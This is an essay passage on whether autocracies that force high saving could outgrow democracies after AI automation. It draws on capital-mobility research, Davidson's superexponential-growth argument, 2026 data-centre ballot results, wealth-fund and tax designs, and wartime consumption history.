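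In *National Saving and International Investment*, Feldstein and Philippe Bacchetta later estimated how much of each extra unit of saving becomes investment at home. Their estimate fell from 0.91 in the 1960s to 0.86 in the 1970s and 0.79 between 1980 and 1986. *The Revival of the Feldstein-Horioka Puzzle and Moderation of Capital Flows* (Duran and Ferreira-Lopes, 2021) examines the link's apparent recovery after the 2008 financial crisis.

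At these values, the leak is fairly small. In the earlier example, an autocracy that saved 70% of its output grew 7.5 percentage points faster than a democracy that saved 45%. If only 79% of the autocracy's extra saving stays at home, that lead falls to 5.9 points.

Economists disagree about why savings stay at home. *Reexamining the National Savings-Investment Nexus Across Time and Countries* (2020), an IMF working paper, finds that market failures fit the data better than the other explanations. Tariffs and shipping costs may also keep savings at home, even when banks can lend anywhere, because sending savings abroad requires a trade surplus.

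The savings that do leave have often gone to countries with slower productivity growth. Gourinchas and Jeanne (2007), in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*, compared 69 developing countries between 1980 and 2000. South Korea invested 32% of its output and its productivity grew by 4.5% a year, but it received almost no net capital from abroad. Madagascar invested 2.8%, its output per worker shrank, and its net capital inflows averaged 6% of output. Standard theory predicts the opposite, since capital should earn more where productivity is rising.

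One possible explanation is that growth raises saving, as it seems to have done in East Asia, so fast-growing countries can pay for their own factories and lend the rest. When China bought American government bonds during its boom, its savings in effect helped a low-saving democracy consume and invest more than it could have on its own.

Automation would probably make capital more mobile. Trammell points out that robot factories don't need skilled workers nearby, so they can go almost anywhere. Investors also wouldn't have to move existing machines, because they could put new ones somewhere else. Suppose an investor owns equal amounts of capital in two countries and, after a tax rise in one, sends all new investment to the other. The second country would have twice as much of that capital as the first after around a decade if the return were 5% a year, and within a year if it were 100%. An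 autocrat who frightened investors could therefore lose a lot of capital quickly, and a democracy with secure property could attract the savings of people who save more than its own citizens do.

Capital controls would keep some savings from leaving the country. If a government forbids its citizens from buying foreign assets and buys none itself, everything the country saves goes into investment at home. China's controls did not have this effect, because its central bank was buying foreign assets. Controls may also push savings into poor projects at home, and foreigners hesitate to invest in a country if they might not get their money out.

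Other countries can also put up barriers. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) presents a model in which political distance between blocs makes it more expensive to invest across them. The losses rise faster than the distance, and they are larger for countries that are behind in AI, which need foreign capital and technology to catch up. Forced saving could replace the missing foreign money but not the technology. The model includes workers and assumes fairly ordinary growth, so its loss estimates may not apply after full automation.

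### Factories at home and wealth abroad

A country's output includes whatever its factories make, even if foreigners own them. Its residents' income includes what they earn on factories abroad. Suppose savers in country A pay for robots in country B that produce 50 units a year, and B taxes the proceeds at 20%. B's output rises by 50, but 40 of that goes to A's savers.

This arrangement is good for A in peacetime, but in a war B has the robots. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which Russia had built up over years of exporting more than it imported. A ruler who saves for the sake of power therefore has good reason to invest at home even when the return is higher abroad.

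### Davidson's case for one country outgrowing the world

So far, the larger country's only advantage has been its head start. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson considers a world in which size itself speeds up growth, and asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage" just by outgrowing everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a lead big enough for complete world domination.

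After AGI, output could pay for more robots and AI researchers, who would raise output and also improve the technology. Growth might then keep accelerating, which Davidson calls superexponential growth. He illustrates it with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. It follows from dY/dt = kY², which makes the growth rate equal to kY. An economy therefore grows faster the larger it gets, and a larger country always grows faster than a smaller one with the same k.

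Suppose one country starts 1.5 times as large as another, and their growth rates start at 0.3 and 0.2 per year. After two years the first is 2.25 times as large, and after three years it is six times as large. The first country's output would become infinite a few months later, which is impossible, so the equation can describe growth only until some limit slows it.

Davidson's equation leaves out saving, but we can add it by assuming k is proportional to the saving rate. A country two thirds the size of its rival then has to save 1.5 times as much to grow at the same rate. If it saves only 1.4 times as much, it falls further behind every year. In an AK economy, by contrast, the country that saves more always overtakes the other eventually. Accelerating growth would therefore weaken the case for forced saving unless the autocracy was already about as large as its rivals or saved far more.

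The first of four objections Davidson considers is trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so their combined size matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries producing the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives roughly that figure; an eightfold rise in America's share would exceed 100%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

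The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. He is not convinced by the objection, but his example assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. A country that could not make advanced chips would lose much more than one that could.

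Countries might also avoid excluding others for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later exclude the other 25, so the 51 may decide not to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

### How quickly rivals could copy

The remaining objection, copying, is the one Davidson finds fairly convincing. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy the product and take it apart. OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing its o1 model with a graph showing that it did better when given more computing power to answer. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, to German factories for example, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. The first robots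 that can build more robots might then be in Germany, which could tax them.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop others from copying its technology. He doubts that the United States would do this by default, since the government would have to block profitable sales and exclude friendly democracies. An autocracy might find it easier to order its companies not to sell, which would be an advantage unrelated to saving.

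In the AK model, copying technology makes output per unit of capital more equal across countries but doesn't change their saving rates, so it erodes a technological leader's advantage but not a high saver's. An autocracy that lost the race to AGI would therefore want technology to spread as widely as possible, because its higher saving rate would then be the main difference left. Worse technology slows growth just as waste does, so if the autocracy saves 70% and the democracy 45%, the autocracy again needs at least 64% of the democracy's output per unit of capital to keep up. Controls on chips and AI models that pushed it below that level would cancel its advantage from saving more.

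Some critics of the essay think a small early lead would be enough for lasting dominance, because copying happens at human speed. If AI lets the leader advance a hundred times faster than normal, and human engineers abroad still need months to work out how a new product was made, the product will be obsolete before they can copy it. One critic calculates that a six-month lead at that pace is like a 50-year lead in military technology at the normal pace. He argues that with that lead, even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

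Davidson replied that engineers abroad would have advanced AI too, which should speed up copying as much as inventing. He accepted that copying might be too slow while only one country has superintelligent AI, which was the period the critic had in mind. But he expects progress in AI software to slow eventually, and other countries to get equally good AI before most of the robots are built. He also thinks the leader would need help from companies such as ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that they would demand a large share of the profits. The critic thinks a superintelligent AI could steal ASML's designs or hire away its suppliers.

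Their disagreement depends mostly on how fast physical capital can multiply. A country with 5% of the world's capital must multiply it nineteenfold to match everyone else, even if the others build nothing. To do that in six months, it would have to double its capital about every six weeks. Binder estimates that the first doublings would each take a year or more. At one doubling a year, a six-month lead makes a country only 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise be, which is useful but far from dominance. If capital can multiply as fast as the critics claim, the contest would be over before a difference in saving had much effect.

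A delay in adopting technology can still matter a great deal when growth is fast. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, assumes that firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. If the cost of machines halves every h years, and machines cost c times as much relative to labour in the poorer country, that country automates

D = h × log₂(c)

years later. With h = 3 and c = 10, the delay is ten years. If both countries grow at 2% a year, a ten-year delay leaves the leader 1.2 times as large as an otherwise identical follower, but at 18% a year it leaves the leader 5.2 times as large. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses similar numbers and finds that average incomes in developing countries would end up at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay.

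However, if one economy trails another by a fixed delay, the ratio between them stays constant once growth is steady, and the follower catches up if growth later slows. A lasting difference in saving rates would keep widening the gap. The great powers would also have much shorter delays than Mali, Coefficient Giving's main example. At 18% growth, a one-year delay makes the leader's economy only 18% larger than the follower's.

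### What would stop the compounding

Energy could slow growth early on. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 a year to 0.48 if electricity from solar panels replaces fossil fuels. The advantage from saving more also shrinks. If one country reinvests 90% of its net output and another 55%, the gap between their growth rates falls from about 0.40 to 0.17. If the high saver started at half the other's size, it would need about four years to catch up, instead of less than two.

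Minerals are another possible limit. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, an online version of Binder's first essay, gave the example of gold. The electronics industry uses roughly 270 tonnes a year, and people have mined around 215,000 tonnes in all of history, enough to last about 800 years at the present rate but less than ten if use doubled every year. Manufacturers would use less gold as the price rose, and Binder argued in an interview with Forethought that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. A shortage could still hurt one country much more than another. China refines around nine tenths of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025.

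Land may eventually matter more than saving. Covering the whole United States with ordinary solar panels would supply roughly a hundred times as much energy as the country uses now, and China has almost the same area. Suppose two countries start at the same size and each can grow a hundredfold. The high saver grows at 0.53 a year and the other at 0.33, as in the earlier comparison between an autocracy and a democracy. After almost nine years, the high saver reaches its limit and is 5.7 times as large as the other. Five years later, the other country reaches the same limit, and the two are again the same size.

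A lead like this becomes permanent only if the country uses it to take something its rivals cannot get back. Davidson suggests the resources of space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country that was temporarily far ahead could claim most of the solar system and keep its lead after growth on Earth stopped. He doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take 90% of those resources, or whether others would insist on a share in proportion to their size.

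### How rivals might respond

Rivals would see the high saver catching up and have several years to react. They could narrow the growth gap directly by investing more themselves. They could also refuse to trade.

An embargo works best early. Trammell gives the example of Switzerland, which gave up its banking secrecy after the United States passed a law in 2010 that threatened uncooperative foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. Switzerland needed access to a much larger economy. A country that grew fast enough could outgrow the countries imposing sanctions, so those countries would have to act while it still needed their chips or minerals.

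Rivals might also attack. If bombing destroyed half of the high saver's capital, evenly across industries, the country would lose about 16 months of growth at a rate of 0.53 per year. An attack on its only advanced chip factory could set it back much longer. A country that plans to overtake its rivals by saving therefore has to survive several years in which they are still larger and have reason to strike first.

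### From output to military power

Output helps most in a long war between countries with similar weapons. In the Second World War, the United States built about 300,000 military aircraft, more than twice as many as Germany. In an automated economy, current output would matter even more. If a country's arms production grows at 0.5 a year, half of all the weapons it has ever made are less than 17 months old, so arsenals built before automation would soon matter little, except for nuclear weapons.

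But weapons don't add to productive capacity, so an autocracy must divide its output between growth and its army. If it cuts reinvestment from 90% to 80% of net output to buy arms, its growth rate falls from 0.53 to 0.47 a year. If it waits to arm until it has overtaken its rivals, it is militarily weakest when they have the most reason to attack.

A larger economy also cannot make up for inferior technology. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842, even though China's economy was several times as large. The page for Forethought's podcast episode with Davidson and MacAskill suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure probably comes from recent history, in which output has doubled about every 30 years. But much of that growth came from better technology, and a country that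 doubled its output by building more of the same machines would not gain a 30-year technological lead. Forced saving would have to pay for research as well as factories. Davidson and Hadshar also expect rival states to compete for the new military technologies that an industrial explosion makes possible.

Nuclear weapons make it even harder to turn a larger economy into dominance. A state that can reliably destroy its enemy's cities can deter an enemy many times its size. To overcome this deterrent, the larger state would have to find nearly all of the smaller state's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down nearly all of its missiles. Mass production would help, since the larger state could place sensors throughout the oceans and build millions of interceptors. The smaller state could respond with more warheads and decoys, or threaten to use its weapons before the defences were ready.

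## Whether voters would hold back investment after automation

A country that forces its people to save can outgrow a democracy only if the democracy invests less. At the growth rates Binder estimates, people who kept the full return on their capital would choose to save more than half of net output. But most voters own very little capital. In figures Trammell and Patel cite, the poorer half of American households own about 1% of publicly traded shares, while the richest 1% own 54%. If machines did all the work, most voters would have to live on taxes paid by the machines' owners.

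### Voters without wages

A majority that owns little tends to vote for higher taxes and transfers as inequality rises, as Boix (2021) explains in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*. Full automation would add to that pressure while eliminating wages, the main thing governments tax. Taxes on employment make up about 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain, according to Transformer. Most of that money would then have to come from capital.

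A tax on the return to capital would slow growth. If the state takes a fraction τ of the return, savers act on what is left, and the Ramsey rule becomes

g = ((1 − τ)r − ρ)/η.

With the earlier values of r = 0.59, ρ = 0.10 and η = 1.5, growth is 0.33 a year without the tax. It falls to 0.21 if the state takes 30% of the return and to 0.13 if it takes half. An autocracy growing at 0.53 would then grow faster by 0.32 or 0.40 a year, instead of 0.20. This assumes that people consume the revenue. A state that invested it could keep growth high.

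Voters might also slow automation itself while they still have jobs to protect. Transformer describes how striking American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get it, but they won protections against fully automated equipment.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres. The side that wanted limits won all but one, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters passed 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses, and defeated 13 that would have favoured development. Nine of these 40 results were not binding.

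Another tracker, which Lundry (2026) describes in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures that day and 46 wins for the restrictive side. But only about 260,000 people voted on them, and Ohio alone had 21. Wording also mattered. Votes on a particular project went 79% against it on average, while procedural rules that never mentioned data centres got only 51%.

People also object more to a data centre nearby than to data centres in general. Lundry cites a poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationwide, while 65% opposed one in their own town. In a national survey that OpenAI paid for, 23% named higher electricity bills as their chief concern about data centres and 15% named harms from AI. Concern about bills supports premise 5 better than a dislike of AI would, because people were refusing to pay for investment whose profits would go mostly to someone else.

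The elections for governor could affect more construction than the local votes. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, finds that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Investors took the threat seriously, and the Nasdaq 100 share index fell 6.4% two days after the vote (Stock and Thornton 2026, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*).

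However, a pause can be lifted, and Thomas notes that the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction are less exposed. Shortly before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, repeated an estimate that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in places with local restrictions faced any delay. They worried more about Texas, which accounts for almost 30% of the capacity they expect the country to add in 2028. Governor Greg Abbott had frozen permits there in September, but the state was issuing them again by 16 November, less than two weeks after he lost his election, according to Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*. His successor has promised her own moratorium until the legislature passes new protections.

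Developers can also build where local voters have no say, and elected state and federal governments can overrule a town. In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission voted 6 to 1 in May against a data centre on city land, and a month later the federal government approved one on public land nearby. Kump (2026) describes this case in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* and adds that West Virginia exempts certified data centres from all local rules.

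A delay would do less lasting damage than a low saving rate. If a democracy growing at 0.33 a year stopped growing for eight months, its economy would end up 20% smaller than it would have been without the delay, but it would not fall further behind after that. An autocracy with a growth rate 0.20 a year higher would open the same gap in just over a year, and the gap would keep widening.

### How soon patience pays

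The main reply to premise 5 is that voters in a fast-growing economy would not have to wait long for their reward. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and each would grow at 0.80 a year if it reinvested everything. The patient country consumes 20% of its net output and grows at 0.64. The impatient one consumes 50% and grows at 0.40. Their consumption is equal when

0.20·e^(0.64t) = 0.50·e^(0.40t),

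which gives t = ln(2.5)/0.24, or about 3.8 years. That is slightly less than one American presidential term. After about 5.4 years, people in the patient country have also consumed more in total since the start.

A government might not have to cut anyone's consumption. Suppose a country starts out consuming 80% of its net output and then freezes consumption at that level, so that all growth goes into investment. After about three and a half years, the economy is four times its original size, and the same amount of consumption takes only 20% of output. If the country had cut consumption to 20% of output on the first day, its economy would be about nine times its original size by then. The freeze therefore causes a one-time delay of roughly 16 months. A democracy whose voters would accept a freeze but not a cut would fall somewhat behind an autocracy at first and then grow just as fast.

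The wait depends heavily on how fast the economy can grow. If the maximum growth rate were 0.15 instead of 0.80, consumption in the patient country would take about 20 years to catch up, and few governments could ask voters to wait that long. Growth would also be slower in the first years of automation, while machine tools were scarce, so voters would see the smallest gains during the period when the government asked the most of them.

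Shocks and mistrust lengthen the wait too. If a war destroyed half of the patient country's capital before its consumption had caught up, catching up would take 6.7 years. The wait would be the same for a voter who saw only an even chance of ever sharing the gains, because halving the odds halves the consumption she can expect. Elections can also come before consumption catches up. After two years, when Americans would next vote for the House of Representatives, people in the patient country would still be consuming 35% less than people in the impatient one.

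Higher average consumption matters little to voters who don't share in it. If the state paid people without capital a fixed sum, they would gain nothing from faster growth and would have a strong reason to vote for a larger payment now. If it paid them a fixed share of national consumption, their income would overtake that of similar people in the impatient country after the same 3.8 years. Unequal ownership therefore undermines democratic saving mainly when transfers don't rise with output.

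### How a democracy could invest more

A democracy could pay for those transfers without discouraging saving. Trammell and Patel argue that in an AK economy, a flat consumption tax that the state hands back in equal payments does not distort saving, because it falls equally on consumption now and later. If the tax rate is 100%, everything costs twice as much, so someone who gives up goods worth 100 before tax saves 200 in cash. At a return of 59%, this becomes 318 a year later and buys goods worth 159 before tax, the same as without the tax. If the state instead taxed the return at 30%, giving up 100 now would buy only 141 a year later.

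If capital had few owners, the revenue from a 100% consumption tax could also let everyone else buy about half of all consumer goods while the economy kept growing at 0.33. To fund the same purchases at the start, a tax on capital income would have to take about 22% of the return, which would cut growth to 0.24.

Trammell and Patel point out two weaknesses of a flat tax. If owners don't believe the rate will stay the same, they will shift their consumption to years when they expect it to be lower. The tax also doesn't stop capital from becoming concentrated in a few hands. Trammell and Patel would therefore still tax capital progressively, even though this would slow growth, to keep ownership and the power that comes with it widely spread. Voters who agreed with them would be choosing slower growth for a reason other than impatience.

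A public wealth fund could also spread ownership. The state buys or takes shares in companies, reinvests part of the return and pays the rest to citizens. If capital returns 0.59 a year and the economy grows at 0.33, the fund can pay out 44% of its return and still keep its share of the country's capital. Norway's rule is much stricter, since its governments aim to spend only about 3% of their fund's value each year. At the same return, a fund that followed this rule would grow at 0.56. If it started with a tenth of the country's capital, it would own as much as all private investors combined in less than ten years.

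Voters with no wages seem unlikely to leave so much money invested. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, which gives them a reason to defend the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than four fifths of voters opposed letting the state spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. But they were protecting their dividends as much as the fund's capital, and disputes over the size of the dividend have dominated state politics for much of the past decade.

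Compulsory pensions have a different problem, because contributions normally come out of wages. Australian employers must pay 12% of each worker's earnings into a retirement account, and after full automation there would be no earnings to take it from. The state could instead give every citizen shares and limit how fast people could sell them. Trammell and Patel think such a limit might be necessary anyway, since a person without wages who spent all his capital could never earn it back. They also suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. An inheritance tax probably reduces saving by less than other taxes on capital do, because about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

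### Wartime Britain and America

The Second World War shows how far democracies can hold down consumption when they feel threatened. Military spending in the United States rose from about 2% of output in 1940 to about 40% in 1943 and 1944, while household consumption fell from about 70% to just under 50%. Americans still consumed about 10% more in total in 1944 than in 1940, according to official figures, because output had grown by about 75%. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that these figures miss hidden price rises and declines in quality, and that living standards fell. Nobody could buy a new car, for example, because the government had stopped production in early 1942.

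Britain's economy had less room to grow, and its government asked more of its people. Military spending exceeded half of national income from 1941, and total consumption fell by roughly 15% between 1938 and 1943. The government rationed food and clothing and raised the standard rate of income tax to 50%. It also adopted a version of John Maynard Keynes's plan for forced saving, treating part of people's income tax as a loan to be repaid after the war. It did not begin the last repayments until the 1970s, when inflation had destroyed most of their value. A voter who remembered this would be right to doubt a government that asked her to consume less now and promised more later.

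These cases are good evidence that elected governments can cut consumption's share of output by 20 percentage points or more within a few years. They are weaker evidence about investment, because most of the money went into weapons, and private investment in the United States fell by around two thirds between 1941 and 1943. Britain also held no general election between 1935 and 1945. Its government kept rationing after the war, partly to leave more for exports and rebuilding, but voters grew tired of it, which helped the Conservatives return to power in 1951. Voters might likewise tire of restraint during a long economic race in which their country was not being bombed.

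### What an autocrat would do with the surplus

Automation would also change an autocrat's incentives. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that rulers gave ordinary people the vote partly because they needed soldiers, taxpayers and educated workers. Machines could replace all three, and AI would make it cheaper to watch people and put down revolts.

Von Knebel thinks rulers might still provide for their people to keep them quiet, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that autocracies of this kind could be the most stable. In a fast-growing economy, this would cost an autocracy or a democracy little, since a fixed level of consumption soon takes only a small share of output. An autocracy's ability to impoverish people safely is therefore a large advantage only in the first few years, or if growth turns out to be slow.

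An autocrat also might not invest what his people don't consume. Suppose a ruler owns everything in his country and follows the same Ramsey rule as an ordinary saver. If he feels secure, he chooses growth of 0.33 a year, no more than a democracy's citizens would choose for themselves. If he thinks he has a 20% chance of losing power each year, his discount rate rises from 10% to 30%, and he chooses growth of only 0.19. He would choose 0.53 only if he felt secure and also cared less than most people about consuming soon, with an η of about 0.9 in the Ramsey formula instead of 1.5. That is plausible for a ruler who wants power more than luxury, but not every ruler does.

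Even a frugal ruler has to reward supporters, pay security forces, and pay others to watch those forces. AI could reduce these costs. In an interview published by Forethought, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein discussed how AGI could make autocracy more competitive. If AI officials and soldiers were loyal, a ruler would no longer need a coalition of people to stay in power, and he could spend their share on factories.

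If AI replaced party officials and generals, an autocrat would also lose the people who now restrain him. More autocracies might then become personalist regimes, the kind that Blattman and colleagues found to grow slowest. Succession would be especially dangerous, because whoever gained control of an automated army would control everything, and rivals would have reason to fight for it. Such a war could destroy, within weeks, capital that took years of forced saving to build.

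In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the best way to navigate the far future. In their interview with Forethought, they accepted that AI weakens the argument that democracies make better use of what people know. They think two other arguments still hold: leaders who need many people's votes have a reason to serve many people, and democracy helps a government make promises that others will believe. The second argument matters a lot for saving, because citizens can remove an elected government that breaks its promise to share the gains, which gives them a better reason to wait. But a later majority can also break the promise by voting to spend the wealth fund.

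Democracy might not last long enough for voters' effect on investment to matter. In Boix's theory, the rich accept elections when losing one would hurt them less than imposing a dictatorship. Fast growth helps democracy survive, because the rich mind taxes less when they have more money than they can use, and competition for votes pushes parties to deal with new problems. Von Knebel instead fears a spiral in which greater inequality makes redistribution more expensive for the rich, who block it and become even richer.

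Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some power even if nobody needed their work, because they could still cause a great deal of destruction. A reader of their essay replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than machines. A state that ran on machines would then have good reason to see a large, free population as a danger to be controlled. If the reader is right, the leading countries might all become autocracies, and comparing their saving rates with those of democracies would be pointless.

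### The objection to making people wait

Some critics object to forced saving even if it works. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen asked in 1850 whether people alive today should be pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on one day. In *Pyramids of Sacrifice* (1974), the sociologist Peter Berger made a similar case against capitalist development in Brazil and communist development in China. He argued that planners know too little about the future to justify making people suffer now, and that those who would suffer should have a say in the decision. The philosopher John Rawls thought that each generation owes something to the next, but that a society should save less while it is poor.

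Part of this objection is weaker if growth is very fast, because most people who gave up consumption would live to get it back. In a rich country, about 4% of the population would die within the 3.8 years of the earlier example. Berger's point about consent is harder to answer. Voters who agreed to wait could reverse that decision if the gains never arrived, but people under an autocrat could not. A ruler who no longer needed their work might never let them consume more.
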